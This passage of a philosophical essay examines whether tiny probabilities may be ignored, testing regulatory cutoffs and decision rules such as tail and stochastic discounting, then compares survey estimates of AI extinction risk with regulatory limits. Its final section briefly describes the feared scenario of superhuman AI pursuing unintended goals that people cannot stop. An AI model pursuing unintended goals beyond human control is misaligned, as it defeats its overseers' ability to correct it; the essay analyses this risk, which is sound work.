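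The agency can keep screening but add a question about whether a hazard could kill many people at once, and analyze any that could. If we generously assume that analysis always finds a free remedy, a $200,000 study is worthwhile for any hazard that causes more than 1/30 of an expected death. The cutoff would then be a probability of 1 in 30,000 for an accident that kills 1,000 people, and about 1 in 240 billion for one that kills everyone. A cutoff meant to save effort has to fall as the stakes rise, so, like the British limit, it doesn't block the mugger's argument.

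### Two cautions about shortcuts

A shortcut that saves money can still be a bad idea. Adler points out that an official could make decisions very cheaply by tossing a coin.

He cautions that individually improbable outcomes may be probable together. Suppose scientists give an 80% probability to a standard model of a poison, which predicts 10 deaths, and 1% to each of 20 other models, which all predict 100. The expected number of deaths is 28. An analyst who drops every model with a probability of 1% or less will report 10. Her error is large because the models she dropped all predict more deaths than the standard one, and applying a cutoff to each model separately doesn't take that into account.

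Adler's other caution is that it is hard to choose the right shortcut. Ideally, an official would pick one whose savings outweigh the harm from its mistakes. But to find out whether a shortcut leads to a mistake in a particular case, she has to know what the full analysis would have recommended, which means doing the full analysis. Choosing the shortcut this way therefore takes more work than the shortcut could save. The standard method for deciding whether information is worth gathering doesn't help, because it requires her to work out the best choice for every result that the inquiry might produce. Adler concludes that some cutoffs are probably justified but that nobody has a good method for telling which.

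This is too pessimistic about hazards that resemble one another. The FDA studied 477 carcinogens once and could then apply the result to any number of packaging chemicals. For $4 million, the agency in the example could fully analyze 20 of the hazards it had cleared, to check that they cause about 0.01 deaths each. But a random sample of 20 would have only about a 2% chance of including the hazard that threatens everyone. Experience with ordinary hazards can therefore justify a shortcut for them, but it provides very little evidence about rare catastrophes.

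Adler considers one more practical reason for cutoffs, which is that a clear rule could make it easier to detect when officials don't do what morality requires. They may favour an industry, for example, or have their own idea of the public good. But he doubts that cutoffs are clear enough for this. A court can easily check whether a car was going faster than 55 miles an hour, but experts regularly dispute whether an agency has estimated a risk correctly. The FDA's packaging rule partly avoids this problem because its test is how much of a chemical people eat, which is easier to check than a probability of cancer.

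### What laypeople think is too small to matter

Defenders of discounting might appeal to the public's views as well as those of officials. In a study published in 2023, Adam Finkel and Branden Johnson surveyed 1,350 laypeople in two samples. They asked one sample about the lifetime risk of premature death from involuntary exposure to a hazard, and the other about the costs that regulation imposes on people. Participants gave the level at which a risk or cost becomes too small to matter and the level at which it becomes intolerable.

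| | Too small to matter | Intolerable |
|---|---|---|
| Added lifetime risk of premature death | 1 in 770,000 | 1 in 570 |
| Cost of regulation to one person | $25 a year | $775 a year |

These are typical answers, and individual answers varied widely. The first figure is very close to one in a million. The study is better evidence of what people think than Buffon's remark about men of 56, because its participants chose a number themselves.

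But the study described a negligible risk as "one so small you would not spend a moment thinking about it". Someone can think a risk isn't worth a moment's thought and still give it some weight. If a life is valued at $6 million, avoiding a 1 in 770,000 chance of death is worth about $8. The people asked about costs typically dismissed $25 a year, so a believer in expected utility who shared their attitude to money wouldn't spend long on the risk either. Like the cancer rules, the survey dealt only with harm to one person, so it can't show whether people's cutoffs depend on the stakes.

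In *Finkel, Johnson, and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes*, Shrader-Frechette (2024) praises the attempt to ask the public but questions what the answers mean. Participants had to name a probability of a rapid, painful death that they considered "effectively zero", which presupposes that a risk above zero can be effectively zero. Many also struggled with probability. Of those asked about risk, 30% got none of four elementary questions right, and only 27% got three or four right. The participants were younger and better educated than American adults overall, so the public might do worse.

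She also objects that people can't sensibly judge one small risk without knowing how many others they already face, just as they can't sensibly write a cheque without knowing their balance. The survey reminded participants that hazards add up, but gave them no figures. She says that 83 million Americans have a cancer risk above 1 in 1,000 from the levels of just four carcinogens already in their bodies. People who knew this might be less willing to dismiss the risk from another chemical. That would be a reason to doubt the survey's number, though a discounter could still say that some lower probability is effectively zero.

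### The discounter's reply that everyone has limits

A discounter can object that Adler's ideal official is irrelevant, because no human being could do her calculations. If people can't consider every possible outcome, it makes little sense to say that rationality requires it. In a passage quoted by Rethink Priorities, Monton makes the related point that we can't assign careful, precise probabilities to the immense number of remote possibilities, and that it's best to ignore them all.

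This is a good reply to anyone who demands that people consider everything. But effort is more worthwhile when more is at stake, for individuals as well as agencies. A pedestrian who has already estimated a one-in-a-billion chance that the mugger's threat is real can't say that calculating the expected deaths is too much work, because it takes only one multiplication.

Monton could answer that the calculation is harder than it looks. Suppose a mugger promises a billion dollars for your wallet, and you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he will pay. If you keep the wallet, a second mugger may come along and offer two billion. You should wait if your chance of getting the second reward that way is more than one in two billion. So you have to distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance from one half as large, and nobody has the evidence to do that.

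In an essay for Rethink Priorities, Hayley Clatterbuck turns this into a general argument. A ruler marked only in centimetres can show that a board is between 10 and 11 centimetres wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Evidence about probabilities has a limited resolution too. A weather forecaster may be able to distinguish a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. Clatterbuck argues that if the evidence can't separate two probabilities, we may treat them as the same in our decisions. So we may treat 50.001% as 50%, and sometimes a minute probability as zero.

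But evidence that can't distinguish a tiny probability from zero also can't show that it is zero. In the essay's example, a missile might deflect an asteroid on course to destroy humanity, and the evidence shows only that its chance of success is between zero and 1 in 900 million. With eight billion people alive, launching it saves between zero and about nine expected lives. Clatterbuck admits that rounding down seems reckless here. Her best answer is that we may act on any probability within the range, and should choose a higher one when underestimating the chance would be worse than overestimating it.

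She thinks rounding down is more reasonable when mistakes are equally serious in every direction. For example, a terrorist might steal the missile and use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. If several such possibilities matter and the evidence can't rank them, a calculation that includes only the most vivid one will be biased, and it may be better to leave them all out. But she concedes that her view could permit rounding down in too many cases. If we always have some credence in a theory on which the outcome is impossible, then zero is always within the range and we are always allowed to round down.

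The argument applies to probabilities that the evidence leaves vague, whatever their size, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't show that tiny probabilities don't matter. The chance that a fair coin lands heads 30 times in a row is about one in a billion, and we know it precisely, so the argument gives no reason to ignore it. Better evidence could also give us reason to stop rounding a probability down. And the policy depends on the stakes because, as in the missile case, we should choose a higher probability when underestimating it would be disastrous.

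FDA didn't round vague probabilities down to zero when it regulated packaging, either. Manufacturers may never have tested an exempted chemical, so the probability that it causes cancer is about as vague as any a regulator faces. FDA supposed that the chemical did cause cancer and that people would eat it every day of their lives, then set the limit so that the added risk would probably still be below one in a million. It did set aside the unlikely possibility that an untested chemical is both a carcinogen and far more potent than most of those its staff had studied. Ignoring that possibility is closer to what Clatterbuck defends, but the worst that could follow is some additional cancers from one packaging material.

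## Whether ignoring small probabilities can be a consistent rule of choice

Even if regulators treated small probabilities as zero whatever the stakes, their practice couldn't show that this is rational unless there is a consistent rule for doing it. Monton thinks we must ignore tiny probabilities, but he admits, in a line Kosonen quotes, that he has no "perfectly rational, reasonable decision theory to hand you just yet". Kosonen's thesis states the candidate rules precisely and tests them.

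### One pair of lotteries under several rules

Suppose a machine picks a whole number from 1 to 100 at random, and you may choose one of two lotteries.

| Number | 1–49 | 50 | 51 | 52–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | $10 | $10 | $100 | Nothing |
| Lottery B | $10 | $100 | $100 | Nothing |

B is clearly better, since it pays more on 50 and the same on every other number. By the principle that decision theorists call statewise dominance, you should prefer one option to another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens and better in some possible case. To keep the arithmetic easy, let utility equal dollars and let the threshold be 3%, which is far too high for real use.

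The simplest rule ignores improbable *outcomes*. In both lotteries the chance of $100 is below 3%, so you drop that prize and scale up the remaining probabilities until they add up to one. A then pays $10 on 50 numbers out of 99, which is worth $5.05. B pays $10 on 49 out of 98, which is worth $5.00. The rule picks A because B trades a chance of $10, which the rule counts, for a chance of $100, which it ignores. Using ordinary expected utility to break ties would stop the rule from being indifferent between nothing and a free but improbable million dollars, but it wouldn't change the choice here, because the rule ranks A strictly above B.

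Another rule ignores improbable *states*, meaning ways the world might be that you don't control, such as which number comes up. You group numbers together if switching between them changes neither lottery's payout, then drop any group with a probability below 3%. That removes 50 and 51. The lotteries are then tied at $5.00, and the tiebreaker correctly picks B.

However, this rule can produce circular preferences. This can happen when the threshold is lowered to 2% and there are three options. X pays $1,000 on 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise, Y always pays $10, and Z pays $1,000 on 1 and $1 otherwise.

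- X beats Y. The numbers 1 and 2 form a single group with a probability of 2%, which is just enough to count, so X is worth $20.
- Y beats Z. Only the number 1 forms a small group, and its 1% drops out, which leaves $10 against $1.
- Z beats X. Z pays different amounts on 1 and 2, so they are now separate groups of 1% each. Both drop out, which leaves $1 against nothing.

Someone with these preferences would pay a little each time to swap X for Z, then Z for Y, then Y for X. She would end up with X again and less money.

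She could avoid the circle by grouping the numbers only once, for all three options together. Then Y comes out best. But if someone withdraws Z, which she wasn't going to choose anyway, X becomes better than Y. She could instead compare each option with a fixed baseline, such as getting nothing, but then she would again mistakenly choose A in the original pair.

The most promising rules adjust the best and worst ends of a lottery. Tail discounting arranges the outcomes from worst to best and removes the threshold probability from each end. With a 3% threshold, A loses 3% from its chance of nothing, all of its 1% chance of $100 and 2% from its chance of $10. B loses 3% from its chance of nothing, all of its 2% chance of $100 and 1% from its chance of $10. Each lottery then has a 48% chance of $10 and a 46% chance of nothing. Rescaling these chances to total 100% gives both lotteries an expected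 value of about $5.11, so the tiebreaker applies and selects B. A related rule, stochastic discounting, keeps the improbable prize but values it as the largest prize that you have a high enough chance of equalling or beating, so it treats $100 as $10.

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $6.00 | $6.90 | B |
| Ignore improbable outcomes | $5.05 | $5.00 | A |
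| Ignore improbable states, comparing A with B | $5.00 | $5.00 | B, by tiebreak |
| Ignore improbable states, comparing each with nothing | $5.05 | $5.00 | A |
| Tail discounting | $5.11 | $5.11 | B, by tiebreak |
| Stochastic discounting | $5.10 | $5.10 | B, by tiebreak |

The Yucca Mountain rule drops improbable events, so it is closest to ignoring improbable states. It doesn't lead officials to cyclical preferences, because they check one repository against fixed dose limits instead of ranking several options. But a theory of rational choice has to rank options.

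Monton answers the complaint about dominance by pointing out that expected utility theory also violates it when a possible state has a probability of zero. For example, suppose an infinitely sharp dart is equally likely to hit any point on a board. If two bets differ only in that one pays extra when the dart hits the exact centre, they have the same expected utility, even though the one with the extra payment is never worse and could be better. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks dominance must never be violated. But the expected utility theorist is indifferent between the two bets, while someone who ignores improbable outcomes strictly prefers the worse lottery.

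### How finely to divide the outcomes

A threshold also can't be applied until someone decides what counts as one outcome. Martin Smith gives the example of a house with a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing each of two types of asbestos, and so a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos at all. If the threshold is 1 in 15,000, the buyer has to consider asbestos when she counts it as one possibility, but she may ignore it when she counts the two types separately, because each is below the threshold.

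If outcomes are divided finely enough, the probability of each one falls below the threshold. In a raffle with 20,000 tickets and a different prize for each, every prize has a probability of 1 in 20,000. A buyer who ignores probabilities that small has no outcomes left to consider, although she is certain to win a prize.

A regulator avoids this difficulty by fixing the substance, the exposed person and the period in advance, as the cancer rules do. If the rulebook lists asbestos as one substance, the inspector adds the two probabilities and acts, but if it lists the types separately, he ignores both. The choice may be arbitrary, but it applies equally to every owner, and none can avoid the rule by relabelling the asbestos. The agency can also amend its list if it finds it too lenient.

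It is harder to see how a principle of rationality could do the same. Two buyers might have the same evidence about the house and care equally about their health, but one thinks of asbestos as a single danger and the other thinks of it as two. If rationality *requires* people to ignore probabilities below the threshold, at least one of these buyers must have divided the possibilities wrongly, and a list that a legislature happened to adopt can't settle which. The view that ignoring small probabilities is only permissible fares better, since it could let each person choose her own divisions and stick to them. But then someone who wanted to ignore a danger could divide it into parts that each fall below the threshold.

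Kosonen considers a less arbitrary way to divide outcomes, which treats two as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. If the two types of asbestos are equally harmful, they count as one outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the buyer has to consider it. But if one type is even slightly worse, they count as two outcomes again, and she ignores both. It would be strange if learning that one type is more dangerous than she thought allowed her to stop worrying about asbestos.

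Stochastic discounting handles this better. It uses the chance of an outcome at least as bad as the milder type, which is 1 in 10,000. The buyer therefore keeps the danger in her calculation but counts the worse type as though it were the milder one. Tail discounting removes a probability of 1 in 15,000 from the bad end and leaves about 1 in 30,000, so she gives the danger about a third of its proper weight. Neither result depends on whether she thinks of asbestos as one danger or two.

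### Each risk separately or all of them together

Someone who fixes what counts as one risk still has to decide whether to compare the cutoff with each risk separately or with the total. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the de minimis principle*, argue that a cutoff will either require people to ignore things they shouldn't, such as a person's certain death, or be unusable for ordinary people with limited time and information.

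If you apply the cutoff to one risk at a time, you repeat the mistake of Parfit's engineers, who ignored each component's risk while the total grew. Applying it to the total avoids this, but then you have to estimate and add up all the risks before you know whether you may ignore any of them. That is more work than most people could do, and the cutoff was meant to save work.

Terje Aven and Seif replied that the principle is still a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". Stefánsson and Lundgren clarified their original argument in response, in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022). The title raises the possibility of ignoring small risks only when we know enough about them. That would be a sensible precaution against bad estimates, but it wouldn't solve the problem of addition, because small risks add up however well we understand them.

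Both sides could be right, since Lundgren and Stefánsson's argument is about normative theories of decision making, and a principle can be useful without belonging in one. An agency can also reduce the problem by dividing up an overall limit. If it wants the total risk from 100 similar sources to stay below 1 in 15,000, it can ignore any source that adds less than 1 in 1.5 million. But this cutoff depends on the number of sources, and the agency set it by adding up small probabilities rather than treating them as zero.

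### Ignoring the abnormal rather than the improbable

Martin Smith responds to the asbestos problem by giving up the probability threshold. He would instead let people ignore outcomes that are sufficiently *abnormal*, meaning that they would need special explanation if they happened. If a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes an hour today, something must explain it, such as a breakdown or roadworks. But if your poker opponent is dealt a better hand than yours, that may just be bad luck, which needs no special explanation. Similarly, a particular lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but its winning wouldn't be abnormal, so Smith's theory doesn't allow you to ignore that possibility.

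Abnormality also combines differently from probability. If two outcomes X and Y can't both happen, the probability that one of them does is the sum of their probabilities. But the abnormality of "X or Y" is the lower of the two:

ab(X or Y) = min(ab(X), ab(Y))

Finding asbestos of one type or the other is exactly as abnormal as finding the less abnormal of the two. So if the buyer may ignore each type, she may ignore both together, and how she divides the possibilities no longer matters.

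Smith allows an agent to choose by ordinary expected utility or by an expected utility that leaves out the abnormal states. Lundgren and Stefánsson object that the second method violates dominance. Suppose two actions differ only in that one does worse in some abnormal state. Someone who ignores that state could choose the worse action. Smith is tempted to accept this, because if you may ignore a state, you may treat actions that differ only in that state as equal. But he also suggests using ordinary expected utility to break ties. With that change, the theory never permits a dominated action.

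Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that illnesses are abnormal, so the theory would let people ignore diseases that are cheap to treat. Smith answers that whether an illness is abnormal depends on the evidence. If you have no symptoms and no known tick bite, having Lyme disease would need an explanation, and he thinks you may reasonably book a holiday without considering it. That would change if you found a rash or a bite.

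Their remaining objection was about severe dangers, such as building materials that give off unusually large amounts of radon, a radioactive gas. Smith replies that a high level isn't abnormal in his sense just because the average is low. It would be abnormal if the materials had passed a thorough test, because we would then have to explain how the test went wrong.

Smith accepts that his theory will sometimes let people ignore a catastrophe, and he thinks it should. In his example, you are choosing between two shops, and the road to one passes closer to some diplomatic buildings. On that road you are very slightly more likely to crash into an envoy's car, keep her from urgent negotiations and so cause a nuclear war. In an expected utility calculation, this risk could outweigh the distance and the prices. Smith thinks you may ignore it even if including it would take no effort.

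This is an attractive treatment of the mugger, whose threat would also need a lot of explanation if it were true. But the formula that solves the asbestos problem causes trouble when many people take the same small risk. Smith wants to ignore the chance of a fatal accident on his own short drive, so such an accident has to be abnormal. Yet it is normal for at least one drive somewhere in the country to end in a fatal accident today. By the formula, an accident on at least one particular drive must then be equally normal. If the evidence about all the drives is the same, an accident on any of them is just as normal, and nobody may ignore the risk. Smith could say that what he knows about his own familiar route sets it apart, but millions of other drivers could say the same. He could instead insist that even one fatal accident somewhere in the country is abnormal, but that would allow a transport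 ministry to ignore deaths it can predict.

### Cibinel's dilemma

The raffle shows that a discounter can't drop every improbable outcome and needs a procedure for deciding which ones to keep. In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023), Cibinel argues that any precise procedure will either give verdicts much like the fanatical ones it was meant to prevent or lead to circular preferences. His main example is tail discounting. ("Nicolausian" refers to Nicolaus Bernoulli.)

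Kosonen's cases show how each problem can arise. The circle with X, Y and Z came from ignoring improbable states. Tail discounting can give a fanatical verdict if the agent already has a fair chance of a very good outcome. Suppose a woman with a 1% threshold thinks she has a 5% chance of going to heaven, and a mugger offers her an additional one-in-a-billion chance of a reward just as good. Tail discounting cuts 1% off the best end of her prospects, which leaves 4% without the offer and 4% plus one in a billion with it. The extra billionth counts in full, so if heaven is good enough, she should pay the mugger. Her neighbour, who doesn't believe in heaven, may refuse the same offer. It is odd that her belief about the afterlife should affect whether she ought to give money to a stranger who is almost certainly lying.

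She could apply stochastic discounting to gains and losses compared with what she would have had anyway. The mugger's offer is then a one-in-a-billion chance of a gain, and she can ignore it whatever else she believes. But according to Kosonen, a rule of this kind must sometimes fail to favour an option that gives at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some.

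Cibinel also considers letting the threshold vary with the context and argues that this leads back to the same dilemma. This argument counts against Nicholas Smith's principle, which lets the threshold differ from one lottery to the next. But Cibinel doesn't conclude that expected utility theory is right. He thinks that without a general framework for discounting, we must either accept the drawbacks of fanaticism or doubt whether a theory of how people ought to choose is possible.

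### Paying to lose a choice

Tail and stochastic discounting give the right answer for lotteries A and B, but both are vulnerable to a money pump. This is a series of trades that each look reasonable to an agent but together leave her with a sure loss. Kosonen's version involves an agent who uses stochastic discounting with a threshold of 2%.

1. The agent holds a gamble. There is a 98% chance that she simply wins $1. Otherwise someone tosses a fair coin, and she wins $1 on heads and loses $1 million on tails. Overall, she has a 99% chance of winning $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million.
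2. A trader tells her that if it comes to the coin toss, he will let her out of it for nothing. She knows that she would accept, because at that point her chance of losing $1 million would be 50%, far above her threshold.
3. Looking ahead, she therefore sees that if she keeps this way out, she has a 98% chance of $1 and a 2% chance of nothing, which is worth 98 cents.
4. The trader also offers to cancel the way out, for a fee of half a cent. She would then be committed to the coin toss. From where she stands now, the chance of losing $1 million is only 1%, so she ignores it, and the gamble is worth about 98.5 cents to her even after the fee.
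5. She pays, and is left with her original gamble minus half a cent.

She could have had the same gamble for free by refusing both offers, so she is half a cent worse off however things turn out. The gamble itself is a much bigger problem than the fee, because its ordinary expected value is about minus $10,000 and she has paid to give up her chance to escape it. Her preferences would be the same if the possible loss were $1 trillion.

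The trick works because the agent's preferences violate a principle called independence. If you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it when there is a fixed chance that you will get some third thing instead of either. The agent prefers getting nothing to the coin toss when those are her only options. But she prefers the coin toss when there is a 98% chance that she will get $1 instead of either, because the probability of disaster then falls below her threshold.

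She might protect herself by resolving at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan, so that she keeps the half cent. But if it comes to the coin toss, she must turn down a free escape from a 50% chance of losing $1 million because of her earlier resolution. Kosonen thinks no reasonable view could imply that she should do this, but admits that a discounter may find the argument circular, since anyone who accepts the original preference has already accepted that committing to the coin toss can be best.

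A discounter who measures gains and losses from what she already has can escape this pump. If the gamble is her baseline, the way out counts as a gain, and she keeps it. But if she starts with nothing and the trader offers her the gamble, the pump works again. It would be strange for the rationality of the rule to depend on who held the gamble first.

This problem is more serious than the arbitrary line between 1/99 and 1/100 that bothered Nicolaus Bernoulli. Agencies regularly face dangers that develop in stages, and a rule that looks harmless before the first stage can commit them to something terrible after it. An agency can abandon its rule when the first warning comes, but if it knows in advance that it would do so, it already has a reason not to treat the probability of the later danger as zero.

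### What the alternatives cost

None of this would vindicate expected utility theory if that theory had worse problems. Kosonen imagines Satan offering humanity a gamble every 50 years. If his coin lands heads, he creates an enormous number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain until the next offer. Even if people accept all 20 million offers over a billion years, the chance that the coin ever lands heads is one in a googolplex (1 followed by 10^100 zeros). If utility has no upper limit, Satan can make the prize large enough that expected utility theory tells people to accept every time, even though they will almost certainly get only a billion years of torture.

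The case also undermines a popular defence of expected utility theory, that people who follow it do best in the long run. Those who refuse will almost certainly do better over all 20 million offers. An expected utility theorist who defends accepting has to rely on principles such as independence instead.

People with unbounded utilities can fall victim to money pumps too, so a defender of expected utility theory can't say that only discounters are open to exploitation. Suppose a player values the St. Petersburg game's prizes in proportion to their size, so that the game has infinite expected utility. Any prize she wins will be finite, so she would pay a fee to exchange it for another ticket. She can predict before the first toss that she is certain to end up paying to replace one ticket with another that offered exactly the same chances. However, this pump requires infinitely many possible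 prizes, whereas the discounter's requires only a 2% chance and a coin, so a discounter is more likely to encounter the pump that exploits her.

A limit on utility would avoid both fanaticism and the infinite game. But the limit has to be low to justify refusing the mugger. If the wallet is worth $60 and you give his threat of five billion deaths a probability of one in a billion, you can refuse only if those deaths are less than a billion times as bad as losing the wallet. If the first death is as bad as losing $6 million, then five billion deaths must be less than 10,000 times as bad as one.

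Later victims, like additional happy lives, would count for less than earlier ones. In an example from Martin Smith, the first person's headache has a disutility of 1, the second person's ½, the third person's ¼ and so on, so the total never exceeds 2. The tenth person's headache hurts just as much as the first person's but counts for only 1/512 as much. Kosonen adds that if the value of an outcome is the sum of people's well-being, a bounded theory will sometimes recommend an option that is better for nobody and worse for some people.

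Philosophers disagree about which of these drawbacks to accept. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson thinks the consequences of rejecting fanaticism are too bad to accept. One of his arguments is that our decisions would have to depend on what we believe about distant events we can't affect, much as the woman's belief in heaven affects how she treats the mugger. In *In Defence of Moderation*, Barrett replies that some of the arguments for fanaticism defeat only the less plausible moderate views, and that fanatics face the more general difficulties too. His reply supports resisting fanaticism, but that doesn't require a cutoff. Someone with bounded utilities gives weight to every possibility, including the mugger's threat, and still refuses to hand over his wallet.

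Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes a position between the two, arguing that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and of its opposite. If he is right, a person can rationally refuse the mugger, but Monton is wrong that everyone must discount. The strong form of the argument from regulators would then fail even if agencies did exactly what it describes. The weak form is only the claim that ignoring tiny probabilities is not absurd, and because every view faces difficulties, it is harder to call any of them absurd. But that conclusion comes from comparing the theories, and it would stand even if no agency had ever adopted a cutoff.

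## Estimates of AI extinction risk compared with regulatory limits

The dispute over tiny probabilities matters for artificial intelligence only if the chance that AI will wipe out humanity is tiny. People who fear this outcome mostly think developers will build systems more capable than any human, these systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and people won't be able to stop them. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, said in September 2026 that such a system could design deadly viruses or carry out devastating cyberattacks, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Human extinction by AI has no precedent, so every estimate of its probability is somebody's judgment.

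### What researchers and forecasters estimate

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its newest results in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and analyzed 1,580. The general question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% at least 25%.

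In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the quartiles of respondents' estimates as 1%, 10% and 25%, with some as high as 100%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey was larger, with 2,778 responses (a 15% response rate). It asked some participants a version of the question that added "within the next 100 years", while the general question has no deadline. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered the general question in 2023, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median has since doubled to 10%, but the mean has risen by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

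Forecasters asked about more specific events have given lower figures. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median probabilities for two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, the probability is 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1% and 10%. Most of humanity could survive such a catastrophe, so the same experts would presumably give lower figures for extinction.

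In an earlier tournament by the same institute, the estimated chance that AI causes extinction this century was near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Kauk notes that subject experts in that tournament differed by roughly a factor of ten from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. If the 3% was the experts' figure and the superforecasters were less worried, the superforecasters' estimate would have been about 0.3%.

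| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Earlier forecasting tournament | Extinction | This century | About 3%; perhaps 0.3% among superforecasters |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow AI progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2030; by 2100 | Median 0.08%; 2% |
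| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2030; by 2100 | Median 1%; 10% |

Some people who work on AI give much higher figures for shorter periods. Evan Hubinger leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* says this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from current models low. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who gave about 50% with no time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or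 coordinated slowdown. These people volunteered their numbers during a public argument about AI companies, so the surveys are a better guide to what researchers typically think.

Two other sets of figures are less useful than they look. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. He doubts that the answers are independent, because the models were probably trained on published surveys. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, IDM reports. But they counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so the result is weak evidence about extinction risk. The study itself reports that when the experts were asked for their three areas of greatest concern over five years, 26.8% picked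 weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

### Extinction as a risk to each person

Human extinction caused by AI would kill everyone alive at the time, so the probability that it happens during someone's lifetime is also her individual risk, apart from the chance that something else kills her first. Ordinary cancer rules already apply a cutoff to individual lifetime risk. An official could therefore compare extinction with one in a million using the test she would use for a drug residue in beef, without a theory of how much worse it is for eight billion people to die together.

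A one-in-a-million chance of extinction, which means about 8,000 expected deaths, would be right at the cutoff. The tournament's 3% is 30,000 times higher. Even 0.3% is 3,000 times the cutoff and three times the 1-in-1,000 risk below which OSHA would not regulate a workplace carcinogen. It is also ten times the 0.03% risk above which American agencies always regulated carcinogens that reached the whole population, in the decisions that Travis and colleagues reviewed.

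The lowest median in the table, 0.08%, is for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people, rather than for extinction. It covers only the years to 2030 in the scenario with slow progress. At that probability, the average person's risk of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 0.008%, or 1 in 12,500, which is 80 times the one-in-a-million cutoff. The expected number of deaths is at least 640,000.

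Not every official limit is so strict. Koessler and colleagues cite British nuclear rules that treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, a 3% chance of extinction is about 1 in 2,500 a year, which is above both limits. A 0.3% chance is about 1 in 25,000 a year, which falls between them. So a person who accepts the superforecasters' 0.3% figure could say that the risk is below the level at which British regulators would forbid a nuclear plant outright, but not that it is low enough to need no further attention. The limits for accidents that kill many people are far stricter, and the limit Kent derived for extinction is about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year.

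The survey figures need a downward correction, because they include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their fate. If only one-tenth of the median researcher's 10% is extinction, the individual risk of death is 1%. For that risk to fall to one in a million, extinction would have to make up just 1/100,000 of the 10%.

A defender of AI development could argue that its benefits justify the risk, which is a better answer than disputing these multiples. A risk above a cutoff usually gets a fuller analysis, in which officials may weigh benefits, and EPA described risks of up to 1 in 10,000 at waste sites as generally acceptable. AI might cure diseases that would otherwise kill many of the same people. The researchers in the newest AI Impacts survey seem to have such benefits in mind. Their median estimate was 10%, yet Portfolio reports that 34% would be most optimistic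 about the next five years if AI developed faster, while 29% preferred the current pace and 34% wanted it slower. But this is an argument for accepting a substantial risk in return for something valuable, and it does not require treating the risk as zero.

Cutoffs also usually apply to a single source, such as one plant or additive, whereas the estimates above are for AI as a whole. The risk from one developer may be much smaller.

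### How sure a sceptic has to be

Many people think these estimates are far too high. Let q be an estimate that a sceptic rejects, w the weight she gives to the possibility that it is right, and r the risk if it is wrong. Her own probability of extinction is

p = wq + (1 − w)r

Suppose that r is zero, the value most favourable to her, so that AI poses no danger if the estimate is wrong. If she gives 1% weight to an estimate of 5%, her probability is still 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. That is 500 times the one-in-a-million cutoff and means 4 million expected deaths.

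To fall below a cutoff c, she needs w to be less than c/q.

| Estimate she rejects | Weight needed to fall below 1 in a million | Weight needed to fall below 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Less than 1 in 100,000 | Less than 1 in 1 million |
| 5% | Less than 1 in 50,000 | Less than 1 in 500,000 |
| 3% | Less than 1 in 30,000 | Less than 1 in 300,000 |
| 0.3% | Less than 1 in 3,000 | Less than 1 in 30,000 |

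For the 5% estimate, she has to be more than 99.998% sure that the true risk is zero. Someone who claimed that much confidence in 50,000 similar disputes should expect to be wrong only about once. Few people have a record of predictions about unprecedented technologies that would justify such confidence.

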